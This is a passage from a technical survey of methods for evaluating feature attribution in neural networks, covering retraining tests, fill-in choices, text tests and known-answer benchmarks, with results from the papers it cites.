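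Hooker and colleagues suggested looking at several removal levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is removed. That helps only if the attribution gives every substitute a high score, but it shouldn't if the model doesn't use one of them. They acknowledged that ROAR can fail for simple models that don't use some features. If the label is "A or D" and the model uses only one of the two, a random ranking can beat the best possible one. They recommended recomputing the attributions after each retraining for such models, but thought this unnecessary for deep networks, which allow every feature to contribute. But a deep network may still not use every feature, so the same failure can occur to some degree.

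### Compact holes do more damage

The tendency to remove whole objects strongly affects accuracy after retraining. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two random rankings on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. One removed scattered pixels, and the other removed a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. With half of each image removed, the retrained network classified 71% of the images correctly for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%.

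Neither ranking used any information about the model, so whether a method is "better than random" depends heavily on which random ranking the tester picks. The best methods on Birdsnap, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad applied to guided backpropagation, also brought accuracy down to about 5%, though this comparison is rough because the two bird datasets are different. Even so, scattered random pixels seem far too easy a baseline for a method that removes whole birds, and an unfairly hard one for a method whose high scores are scattered but clustered enough to leave most of the bird visible.

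Song and colleagues then took nine kinds of map and blurred them slightly, either with a Gaussian filter or by replacing each score with the highest score nearby. They tested these on CUB-200, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (house numbers) at three removal levels, which made 81 comparisons for each filter. The Gaussian filter improved the ROAR result in 76 of them and the other filter in 74. The blurriness of the original maps also predicted their results, with a linear fit accounting for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

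Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Blurring uses only the map, not the model, so the blurred map cannot contain more information about the model than the original did. A better ROAR result therefore doesn't prove that a map is more informative. They also construct an extreme case with two features, where only the first determines the label. The original attribution identifies whichever feature the model relies on. A processing step then always ranks the first feature highest, which improves the ROAR result even though the attribution no longer depends on the model.

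The theorem is sound, but it doesn't quite show that the improvements from blurring were spurious. Blurring a noisy photograph also adds no information, yet it can bring each pixel closer to its true value, and blurring an attribution might likewise make it more accurate. The result for scattered pixels and rectangles is harder to explain this way, because those rankings contained no noise to remove.

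*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported the same effect. Its attribution method did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM, which gives smooth maps. Smoothing the method's own maps removed the difference.

### Negative scores leave evidence behind

The second clue was that results improved when Hooker and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) explains why. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so strongly negative features stay in the image until last. These features are evidence for other classes, which can make them very useful to a new model.

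Suppose a pen stroke appears in 100 images, of which 60 show a nine and 40 show a four. The original model treats the stroke as evidence for a nine, so the stroke gets a positive score in the nines and a negative score in the fours. ROAR removes it from the nines and leaves it in the fours. An image with the stroke had a 40% chance of being a four before the removal and is certain to be one afterwards. The new model learns this quickly, and its high accuracy lowers the ROAR score of an attribution that may have been entirely correct. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this for features that classes share.

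An attribution method can correctly give negative scores to parts of the object itself. Most classifiers turn a raw score for each class into probabilities that add up to one. If a patch of fur raises the raw score for "cat" by 1 and the raw score for every other class by 2, it lowers the probability of "cat", so its correct attribution for that probability is negative.

Cai and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the sign. The other is to keep the highest-scored features, remove the rest and retrain, in which case a higher accuracy is better. The table compares this second test with ROAR, using the same attributions. It gives accuracy in per cent after the removal of 90% of the pixels. (STL10 contains photographs in ten classes at a higher resolution than CIFAR-10.)

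| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, highest removed (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, highest kept (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, highest removed | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, highest kept | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL10, highest removed | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
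| STL10, highest kept | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

On MNIST, Integrated Gradients went from last place to first. The CIFAR-10 rows support the explanation about signs especially well. For gradients and SmoothGrad, the lowest-scored tenth of the pixels was slightly more useful to a new model than the highest-scored tenth, as we would expect if both ends of the ranking hold important pixels and differ mainly in sign.

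Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the highest-scored pixels, but dismissed this test because it hardly separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison was uneven because some methods gave signed scores and others, such as VarGrad, gave only magnitudes. ROAR's apparent ability to separate the methods therefore came partly from the sign problem.

Cai and colleagues also replaced retraining with fine-tuning, which continues training from the original model's weights, to save computation and stay closer to the original model. The version that needs the least computation updates only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it took about a hundredth of the computation. It also partly answers the objection about different models, because the layers that process the image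 don't change.

Cai and colleagues make a weaker case for the new tests than against ROAR. They judge the tests largely by whether the rankings agree with theory, which they take to imply that Integrated Gradients should beat SmoothGrad and that SmoothGrad should beat plain gradients. The tests that keep the highest-scored pixels give that order on the three small datasets. But when Cai and colleagues removed the pixels with the largest scores of either sign and fine-tuned only the final layer, plain gradients did slightly better than SmoothGrad on all three. The tests also favor Integrated Gradients, because they fill in removed features with the same replacement value that it uses. On ImageNet with a Swin transformer, Integrated Gradients did hardly better than random. Cai and colleagues blame the attribution method for this result, although they blamed the test when the method did poorly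 on ROAR.

Both conclusions may be right. Integrated Gradients can miss features that cancel out. For the function (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1), with zeros as replacement values, it scores both features 0, although setting either one alone to zero would raise the output from 0 to 1. But nobody has shown that this happened in the transformer, and agreement with theory can't validate a test if disagreement doesn't count against it.

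### The outline of the hole can give the class away

Another problem with retraining is that the new model can learn to predict the label from the position of the removed pixels. This also affects tests that keep the highest-scored pixels. For example, a model might have to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, and ROAR covers it with a constant colour. The new model can still find the correct answer from the position of the blank area.

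Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a network only on masks, black-and-white images that showed which pixels an attribution had selected but not the colours of those pixels. When the masks came from Integrated Gradients smoothed with SmoothGrad, the network predicted the class with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

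They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the contribution of the remaining pixel values, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information the mask gives about the class, and the third is the part of that information that cannot be recovered from the altered image. When the fill is a constant colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the result includes all of the mask's information about the class.

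The direction of the error depends on the test. In ROAR, a leak keeps accuracy high and makes a good attribution look bad. When the tester keeps only the highest-scored pixels, the same leak makes an attribution look good. The 99% that Integrated Gradients reached on MNIST may therefore be partly due to the digit's outline, which the positions of the kept pixels would trace regardless of their values.

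Rong and colleagues' solution is a fill that hides the mask. They call it noisy linear imputation, and their test ROAD, for RemOve And Debias. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

removed pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If some neighbours are missing too, a computer solves all their equations together. Adding a little random noise then stops a network from recognising filled pixels by their exact averages. When Rong and colleagues trained a network to spot filled pixels, it was almost perfect with a constant fill but made many more errors with this noisy fill.

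Noisy linear imputation produces more natural-looking images, which makes it possible to skip retraining. With this fill, the rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-scored pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-scored were removed first (1 means identical rankings). With a constant fill, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09. Noisy linear imputation also made the rankings from the two removal orders agree far better. Evaluating one method this way took 33 seconds, compared with more than an hour for ROAR.

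The fill adds little new evidence, but it can leave the old evidence in place. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so the average of a pixel's neighbours is usually close to the original pixel. If a model recognises ships by blue water, removing scattered pixels from the water and filling them with the surrounding blue changes almost nothing. Removing a compact region loses more information because it is harder to fill from its edges. This fits what Song and colleagues found when they repeated their experiment with ROAD. Blurring the maps improved the results in 76 or 78 of the 81 comparisons, depending on the filter, slightly more often than with ROAR.

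### How the replacement value reorders the methods

If the model isn't retrained, the results depend heavily on what replaces the removed features. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with each of 11 replacements. These included zeros, the mean, random noise, shuffled nearby pixels and versions of the image that kept only some of its spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed markedly with the replacement, for both a ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

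Even the simple loan model from the first section shows this effect. Setting a feature to zero changes the applicant's score by the feature's coefficient times its value, which is 8 points for income, 5 for savings and 3 for time in the job. If the tester instead adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to a feature, the average change depends only on the coefficient. It is 1.5 points for time in the job, 1 for income and 0.5 for savings, so time in the job moves from last place to first.

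Picard and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models in general. Occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input get the best possible deletion score when removed features are replaced with zeros. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad get it when uniform noise is added instead. As with infidelity, the methods that score best are the ones that match how the tester changes features.

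Insertion rankings changed much less across the 11 replacements, which Picard and colleagues consider a weakness. They used the network's internal features to measure how far each altered image was from the nearest training image. In deletion, 80% of the score came from steps at which the image still resembled the training data, whereas in insertion 80% came from steps at which it did not. The methods that do best on insertion are those that make the image recognisable to the network in the fewest steps, and these are much the same whether the starting image is grey, noisy or blurred. The measurements fit this explanation without quite proving it, but they show that a stable ranking can come from an artefact common to all the settings.

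They also checked whether the replacements were neutral. An image made only of the replacement should not lead the network to favour any class, but for most of the 11, the network confidently predicted one. The fill itself was therefore adding evidence, even when it was a grey or black that looks empty to people. The replacements that removed the most information from the photograph also made it the most unlike the training data.

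Their own replacement is an image tailored to each network. They start from the average frequency content of natural images and adjust its arrangement until the inputs to the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The prediction then depends on almost nothing except any fixed bias terms in that layer. This gave a better trade-off than the other replacements, but the image is neutral only as a whole. Pasting a piece of it into a photograph creates new edges and textures, which may affect the prediction.

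Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) had tried to separate the effect of removal order from that of the fill. In their tests, the ranking of six attribution methods also changed with the fill. To make the results consistent, they proposed SRG, a score that combines removing the highest-ranked features first with removing the lowest-ranked first. When Picard and colleagues tried SRG with more methods and a wider range of fills, it did not fully stabilise the ranking of methods. Using both orders can cancel damage common to them, but a fill that suits one method's maps better than another's can still affect the difference between the two orders.

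### Deleted words and borrowed words

On text, a tester can delete words and close the gaps, but this often leaves text that nobody would write. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared deleting words with replacing them with stretches of text from other examples in the dataset, excluding words that give the label away.

ICE keeps the top fifth of the words, removes or replaces the others, and measures how much of the original prediction remains. It then does the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of those selections that the attribution beats. Since the random selections go through the same treatment, any harm it does to all inputs alike cancels out. This improves on raw scores such as comprehensiveness, which have no random baseline.

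Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models with four English datasets. The largest difference between deletion and borrowed text, 44 percentage points, was for attention in Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention's win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with borrowed text, while the win rate for gradients hardly changed (83.7% and 83.4%). Attention therefore did slightly better than gradients with deletion but far worse with borrowed text.

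Such a large gap was unusual. Across the 21 combinations of model and dataset with short texts, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points and the mean was 4.6. Deletion gave the higher win rate in two-thirds of these combinations. On long film reviews, borrowed text gave the higher win rate for most models. Attention on Llama 3.2, for example, had a win rate of 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with borrowed text, perhaps because what remains after deleting four-fifths of a long review barely resembles a review.

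They also report that the attribution did worse than random in 18 of the 56 English settings that used deletion, 14 of them with gradients. In one film review, for example, gradients picked out "a" and "movie" rather than "gorgeous" and "seductive". But "worse than random" here means any win rate below 50%. Half of the 18 were between 45% and 50%, and only two were below 40%. Ties also count as losses, so even a random ranking should come out slightly below 50%. It would be safer to say that the attribution showed no advantage over random words in about a third of the settings, and was clearly worse in a few.

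Borrowed text adds evidence of its own, because a sentence from another review can carry an opinion even after its most obvious opinion words are removed. The fillers in one of Basu and Chakraborty's illustrations include "slow" and "familiar". They defend the method as a test of whether the selected words keep their influence in a realistic text. This is reasonable to test, but it is a stricter requirement than the model having used those words in the original.

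They advise using both treatments and trusting a result when the two agree. In four cases where the attribution had plainly picked irrelevant words, both gave it a win rate of 0%. Agreement is better than disagreement, but four cases are few, and two settings can agree because they have the same flaw, as the insertion results on images show. ICE's two treatments may share a flaw too, since both test the selected words without most of their original context.

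### Generated and adversarial fill-ins

One way to avoid unnatural inputs is to replace the removed features with realistic ones. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, fill the removed regions with a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into an image step by step. Their test, FUD, is meant to produce completed images that are coherent and close to the classifier's training data. FUD's results differed significantly from those of earlier tests, and they consider FUD's more reliable.

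Filling a removed region with natural-looking content can restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by looking for snow. A faithful attribution highlights the snow, so the tester removes it. A generative model then fills the gap to match the dog and the remaining snowy landscape, which puts the snow back. The classifier's output doesn't change, so the faithful attribution fails the test. An unfaithful attribution that highlights the animal might score no worse, and the fill could even put more snow where the animal was.

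This is a risk for FUD too, because its diffusion model completes the image from what remains. Such a test arguably just measures a different effect, that of replacing a region with other content plausible for the scene. If the surroundings make snow almost certain, the classifier could have inferred most of what the removed snow showed. But the classifier may rely only on the removed patch and never make that inference, and then the test would miss a dependence that a plain grey square might reveal. Filling each hole many times and averaging would reduce the influence of any one generated detail, but nearly every fill would still contain snow.

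Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM* (Adversarial Information Masking), take the opposite approach and compute the fill from the tested model itself. They use an adversarial example, which is an input with small changes designed to make the model fail. They add a little noise to the original input, then change all the features over ten steps in whichever direction increases the model's error, keeping the total change within a limit. They set the limit so that the fully altered input reduces accuracy to about chance. To remove a feature, they replace its value with the one from the adversarial example. They remove features in both orders and measure the area between the two accuracy curves.

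They compared this with zeros and with an extended version of ROAD's interpolation, on images, audio and EEG recordings of brain activity. The method that came out as most faithful depended on the fill:

| Data and features | Adversarial fill | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Audio waveforms | Absolute gradient | Absolute Integrated Gradients | Absolute Integrated Gradients |
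| Audio spectrograms | Absolute SmoothGrad | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG channels | SmoothGrad-Squared | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG time windows | SmoothGrad-Squared | Absolute gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG frequencies | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

Some of these differences are negligible. On images, SmoothGrad-CAM++, a smoothed variant of Grad-CAM, had an area of 0.538 and Grad-CAM had 0.533, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Others are complete reversals, as with plain gradients on audio spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. Plain gradients had the largest area of any method with interpolation, 0.657, but only 0.003 with the adversarial fill, about the same as random scores.

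Hsieh and colleagues' main evidence for their fill is a check with random scores. A random ranking has no meaningful top or bottom, so the area between its two curves should be zero. The average area was at most 0.003 in all six rows with the adversarial fill, but it reached 0.088 with interpolation on spectrograms and 0.126 with zeros on EEG time windows. The adversarial fill also gave the most consistent rankings across the two removal orders in 30 of 48 settings.

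Of all the fills here, though, the adversarial one most clearly adds evidence of its own, because it is designed to push the model towards a wrong answer. It also seems likely to favour certain methods. Each step moves every feature by the same amount, up or down, according to the sign of its gradient. To a first approximation, the harm done by replacing a feature is then proportional to the absolute size of its gradient, so a ranking by absolute gradients should do well almost by construction. In four of the five audio and EEG rows, the best method under the adversarial fill did measure the size of the gradient and ignore its sign. Plain gradients rank strongly negative features last, even though replacing them with this fill does as much damage as replacing strongly positive ones, which would explain why plain gradients looked random.

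The check with random scores shows that the fill does not create a difference where none exists, but it cannot detect this kind of bias, because random scores do not resemble any particular method. A feature can also be easy to attack without having contributed much to the original prediction, and a feature that contributed a lot can be hard to attack if the output has levelled off. For example, a clearly visible dog's face may have raised the probability of "dog" so close to its maximum that small changes to the face hardly affect it, while faint noise elsewhere in the picture still can.

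## Tests on models and data with a known correct answer

A known-answer test compares each attribution with one that the experimenters know to be correct, whereas in perturbation and retraining tests they infer what a model used from how it responds to damaged inputs. Researchers call the correct answer the "ground truth", but they use the term for three different things: the rule that generated the labels, the mechanism inside a hand-built model, and a person's annotation, such as a box drawn around the object in a photograph.

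Of these, only the mechanism describes the model itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show this in *AttributionLab* with a network trained on two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge. The other has a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network labelled both images correctly, and still did so when given only the objects near the edges, but it did no better than guessing when given only the central objects. The central objects predicted the label perfectly, and a human annotator would surely have marked them, but the network didn't use them. A faithful attribution would therefore assign them no importance, which would lower its score if it were judged against either the labelling rule or the annotation.

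Training on two images makes such a shortcut unusually easy, but correlated features can have the same effect in a large dataset. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes a table whose labels depend only on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model can be accurate while using only C and D. An explanation that names C and D is then right about the model, but looks wrong when checked against the labelling rule.

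The designer of a known-answer test therefore has to build the model, or else train one and show that it uses the intended feature.

### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues chose every weight in their networks themselves. Their main network identifies which colour covers the most pixels in an image. Each image contains four patches of different colours on a nearly black background (RGB 20, 20, 20).

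The network recognises exact colours using ordinary layers and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a whole number x, the following expression equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise:

Gᵢ(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

Subtracting G₅ from G₄ gives a detector for the number 5. Detecting a colour requires three such detectors, one each for its red, green and blue values. Adding their outputs, subtracting 2 and applying ReLU gives 1 for the target colour and 0 for any other. Convolutional layers then count the detections of each colour, and a final step turns the counts into probabilities.

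In the answer key, every pixel of the winning colour scores +1, every pixel of a competing colour −1 and every background pixel 0. These scores capture only one of several things an attribution could measure, namely each pixel's contribution to the comparison of colour counts. They don't measure its effect on the final probability. If the winning colour has 500 pixels and each competitor has at most 450, the winner's probability differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²¹, so removing one pixel has no measurable effect on it.

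To compare a map with the key, Zhang and colleagues scale the scores to lie between −1 and 1 and calculate precision and recall. With a for a pixel's score in the map and g for its correct score,

precision = Σ|a · g| / Σ|a|

recall = Σ|a · g| / Σ|g|

Precision is the share of the map's total score that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the share of the correct total that the map recovers. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a method fails if its F1 is below 0.5. For example, suppose the correct scores for four pixels are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a map gives them 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.6, so it passes.

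The pass mark is fairly arbitrary. A map that gave every pixel the same score would have perfect recall and would pass on any image where at least a third of the pixels mattered.

| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | With the true background colour as the replacement value | With black |
| LIME | With super-pixels from Quickshift or SAM | With super-pixels from Felzenszwalb's algorithm |
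| DeepSHAP | When the test ignores signs | When the test checks positive or negative scores separately |
| Grad-CAM, IBA, ExPerturb | On positive contributions, against a blurred answer key | Not designed to find negative contributions |

LIME gives every pixel in a super-pixel the same score, so it does badly when a super-pixel mixes relevant and irrelevant pixels. SAM, a neural network trained to outline objects, drew the best boundaries, and LIME with SAM also passed at a stricter threshold of 0.6. Grad-CAM's enlarged maps are blurry, which lowers their precision. IBA, which adds noise to a network layer to find the parts the prediction needs, and ExPerturb, which searches for a small region that preserves the output, also give smooth maps. Blurring the answer key makes allowance for the smooth maps of all three methods.

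Integrated Gradients and occlusion failed because they were run with black as the replacement value. Black looks almost identical to the true background, but Zhang and colleagues had built the network to behave erratically on unfamiliar colours, including black, to imitate a trained network on out-of-distribution inputs. A user of an ordinary network would have no way to notice that black was a bad choice. DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by passing differences from a replacement input back through the network, was also run with black, which may explain some of its wrong signs.

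Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check the perturbation tests. They ranked eight attribution methods by F1 and compared this ranking with those from insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, a form of faithfulness correlation that they averaged over sets of every size. When the network behaved erratically, the rank correlations were 0.02 for insertion, 0.47 for deletion and 0.65 for Sensitivity-N, so insertion's ranking was essentially unrelated to the correct one. Without the erratic behaviour, the correlations rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. The two sets of correlations aren't directly comparable, because the F1 ranking counted only positive contributions in one case and all contributions in the other. Eight methods are also few for a rank correlation.

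### Unit tests for single behaviours

Software engineers write unit tests, small checks that each cover one function of a program. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, do the same for attributions on tables. Each of their hand-built networks has one behaviour that might cause trouble:

- **Interaction:** a yes-or-no feature sets the weight of a numerical one. In a credit model, for example, salary might count for more in one age group than in another.
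- **Cancellation:** a yes-or-no feature cancels a numerical one. A normal temperature is reassuring in a patient, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.
- **Meaningful zero:** a value of zero affects the output, as a heart rate of zero would.
- **Discontinuity:** the slope of the output jumps. ReLU(x − 100), for example, is flat below 100 and rises above it.

The correct scores come from setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. The table gives the mean squared error of each method's scores, so lower is better. The "weighted sum" column covers a linear model, included as an easy case.

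| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Cancellation | Meaningful zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.000 |

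Gradient times input fails on the meaningful zero because multiplying the gradient by an input of zero always gives a score of zero. In the cancellation case, the conflicting features make the gradients inside the network zero, so the gradient-based methods give both features a score of zero and don't reveal the conflict. LIME and KernelSHAP fit linear models, which cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature.

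KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, but their errors on cancellation were 0.470 and 0.055, respectively. Since they have the same target, most of that gap must come from how accurately they estimate it. The remaining error of Shapley value sampling is harder to interpret, because a method that divides an interaction differently from the answer key gets an error even if its estimates are perfect. The loan bonus in the first section, for example, could reasonably be divided in several ways.

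The discontinuity test has no known correct answer. Lee and colleagues instead measured how far the scores moved after a tiny change to the input, and scores from Shapley value sampling moved least (0.83, against 1.90 for the gradient-based methods). This tests stability, not necessarily faithfulness, because if the model's slope jumps, a faithful account of the slope has to jump too.

Another of their networks exposed a fault in the widely used library Captum. Some of the network's features add the same amount to every class score, so they cannot affect the class probabilities and their attributions should be zero. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference input back through the network, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended for raw class scores. Captum applied the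 step when explaining probabilities and left it out when explaining raw scores. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On an ordinary network, where the correct attributions are unknown, it would have been hard to tell this fault from a strange but accurate attribution.

### Forcing a trained model to use a planted feature

Hand-built networks are rare outside such tests, so other researchers train a model in the usual way and control the data. It is hard to prove that the model learned what they intended. In one earlier dataset of dogs and birds, the background always matched the label, and the designers treated the background as the correct answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on this dataset and found that it was accurate when given only the background, but also when given only the animal. They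 raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), where a model meant to use a foreground object could have relied entirely on the background.

Their own solution is to remove the original link between image and label before adding a new one. They take photographs of two bird species and label each image by coin toss, so that nothing about the bird predicts the label. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image with a positive label. A model that ignores the artefact would get half the test images right on average. With 200 test images, its chance of reaching 95% accuracy is below 10⁻⁴³, so a model that accurate must be using the artefact.

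A model can also use the absence of a mark. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the model may recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution scores in any area where an artefact could have appeared.

In one study, researchers trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of artefact: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. For the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the altered area. SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, did best, but on average only 69% of its total attribution fell in an area that covered 40% of the image. Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse. Most methods found the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence.

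Requiring nearly 100% is a little too strict. High accuracy proves that the artefact decides the label, but other pixels may still shift the probability without changing the label. The measure also sums absolute scores, so faint noise over a large area can add up to a large total. Neither point explains why the methods did so much worse on some artefacts than on others, or why their scores mostly did not rise as a network learned to depend on the artefact.

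For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The models reached over 97% accuracy, which required using the articles. Yet articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 10.3% of the attention on average over 11 training runs. The network processes each review word by word in both directions before it computes attention, so a neighbouring word's representation can carry information about the article. This would explain how the model can use the articles while giving them little attention, and it is a good reason not to read attention weights as scores for the input words.

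Researchers have planted known answers in graphs and time series as well, where the form of the data brings its own complications.

### Taking the answer key from the trained model

For tabular data, the coefficients of a simple model can serve as the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues train logistic regressions and compare attributions with their coefficients. These coefficients show exactly what the model learned because they come from the trained model rather than from the data.

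One of the benchmark's measures is the share of feature pairs that an attribution puts in the same order as the key. On HELOC, a dataset of home-loan applicants, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored 1.000, LIME 0.923, SHAP 0.603 and gradient times input 0.599. Random scores got 0.500. The key ranks features by the model's coefficients, whereas SHAP estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction, so SHAP can score low even when its values are correct. In the loan model from the first section, for example, the applicant's contributions are correct, but their order agrees with that of the coefficients on only one pair in three. Plain gradients were bound to get a perfect score because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients. The perfect score for Integrated Gradients suggests that the benchmark used a version that leaves out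 the usual multiplication by the difference between the input and the replacement value.

Agarwal and colleagues also generate data to prevent the A, B, C, D problem. They draw points in well-separated clusters, make the features independent within each cluster, and use a random subset of features to determine each cluster's labels. They prove that any accurate model must then follow the labelling rule. A model could still use the other features to identify a point's cluster, so this answer key best suits attributions that describe small changes within a cluster.

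*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, a library that generates tables from known probability distributions with an adjustable correlation between features. Because the distribution is known, XAI-Bench can replace a removed feature with values drawn from its exact distribution given the remaining features, which is impossible on real data. It uses these replacements to calculate the trained model's own Shapley values and measures how well each attribution correlates with them, so the test doesn't assume which features the model learned to use.

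For a neural network trained on features with a correlation of 0.5, SHAPR scored 0.930, SHAP 0.810, LIME 0.711 and random attributions 0.004. SHAPR is a version of SHAP designed for correlated features, so it estimates the same values that this test uses as the correct answer.

The key can also assign nonzero values to features the model doesn't use. Suppose a model's output is x1, and x2 has a correlation of 0.5 with x1. Both have an average of 0, and both equal 1 for this input. Someone who knows only x2 would predict an output of 0.5. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives x2 a Shapley value of 0.25 and x1 a value of 0.75, although changing x2 would never change the output. Liu and colleagues recognise the problem and offer an alternative that treats removed features as independent of the rest. They recommend it for questions about the model, such as why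 it rejected a loan application, and the version that uses correlations for questions about the data.

The same idea works for images if the experimenters can remove objects or parts cleanly. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. To measure how much a model relies on the beak, they rendered the same bird without one and recorded the drop in the class score. They also included birds with missing parts in the training set, labelled with every species that the remaining parts would fit, so that a beakless bird is not an out-of-distribution input. They then ranked the parts by the model's measured dependence on them, and used this ranking as the correct answer against which to compare the attribution's ranking.

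This avoids most of the problems with grey squares and generated fill-ins, but not the problem of redundancy. The 50 species are a small sample of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. Hesse and colleagues state that their test treats each part as if the model processed it separately, which may not be true. All 24 combinations of network and explanation method they tested were weak at ranking the parts by importance, although most methods found the important areas. The ranking of the methods themselves also changed from one network to another.

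### The pointing game and other location scores

Far more image papers use human annotations, because large datasets already have them. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if its highest-scored pixel lies inside the annotated object, and the method's result is the share of hits. Another common measure, intersection over union, takes the pixels scored above a threshold and divides the area they share with the annotation by the total area the two cover together.

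Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, set out the weaknesses of these scores. Always pointing at the centre of the photograph does well in the pointing game, because photographers tend to put the subject there. A map scores higher on intersection over union if it fills the whole object, although the model may need only part of it. Both scores rest on the assumption that the model uses the object, so a high score alone shows only that a map is plausible. Image classifiers have failed to recognise a cow on a beach and have reported a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. For such a model, a faithful map would highlight the grass and do badly in the pointing game, like the map in the first section that included the butterfly's leaf.

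Location scores are more informative when the experimenters can rule out the background as a source of the model's answer. Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 solid shapes on a plain grey surface, with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The program that generates each question also identifies the object it is about, so nobody has to label the objects by hand. The background is the same everywhere, the objects appear at random positions, and the question determines which one matters. They trained a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and used only its correct answers for the main comparison.

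They measured the share of the total score that fell on the target object, which they call mass accuracy. They also took the top-scored pixels, equal in number to the target's pixels, and measured the share that fell on the target, which they call rank accuracy.

| Method | Mass on the target | Mass on any object | Rank accuracy, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
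| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
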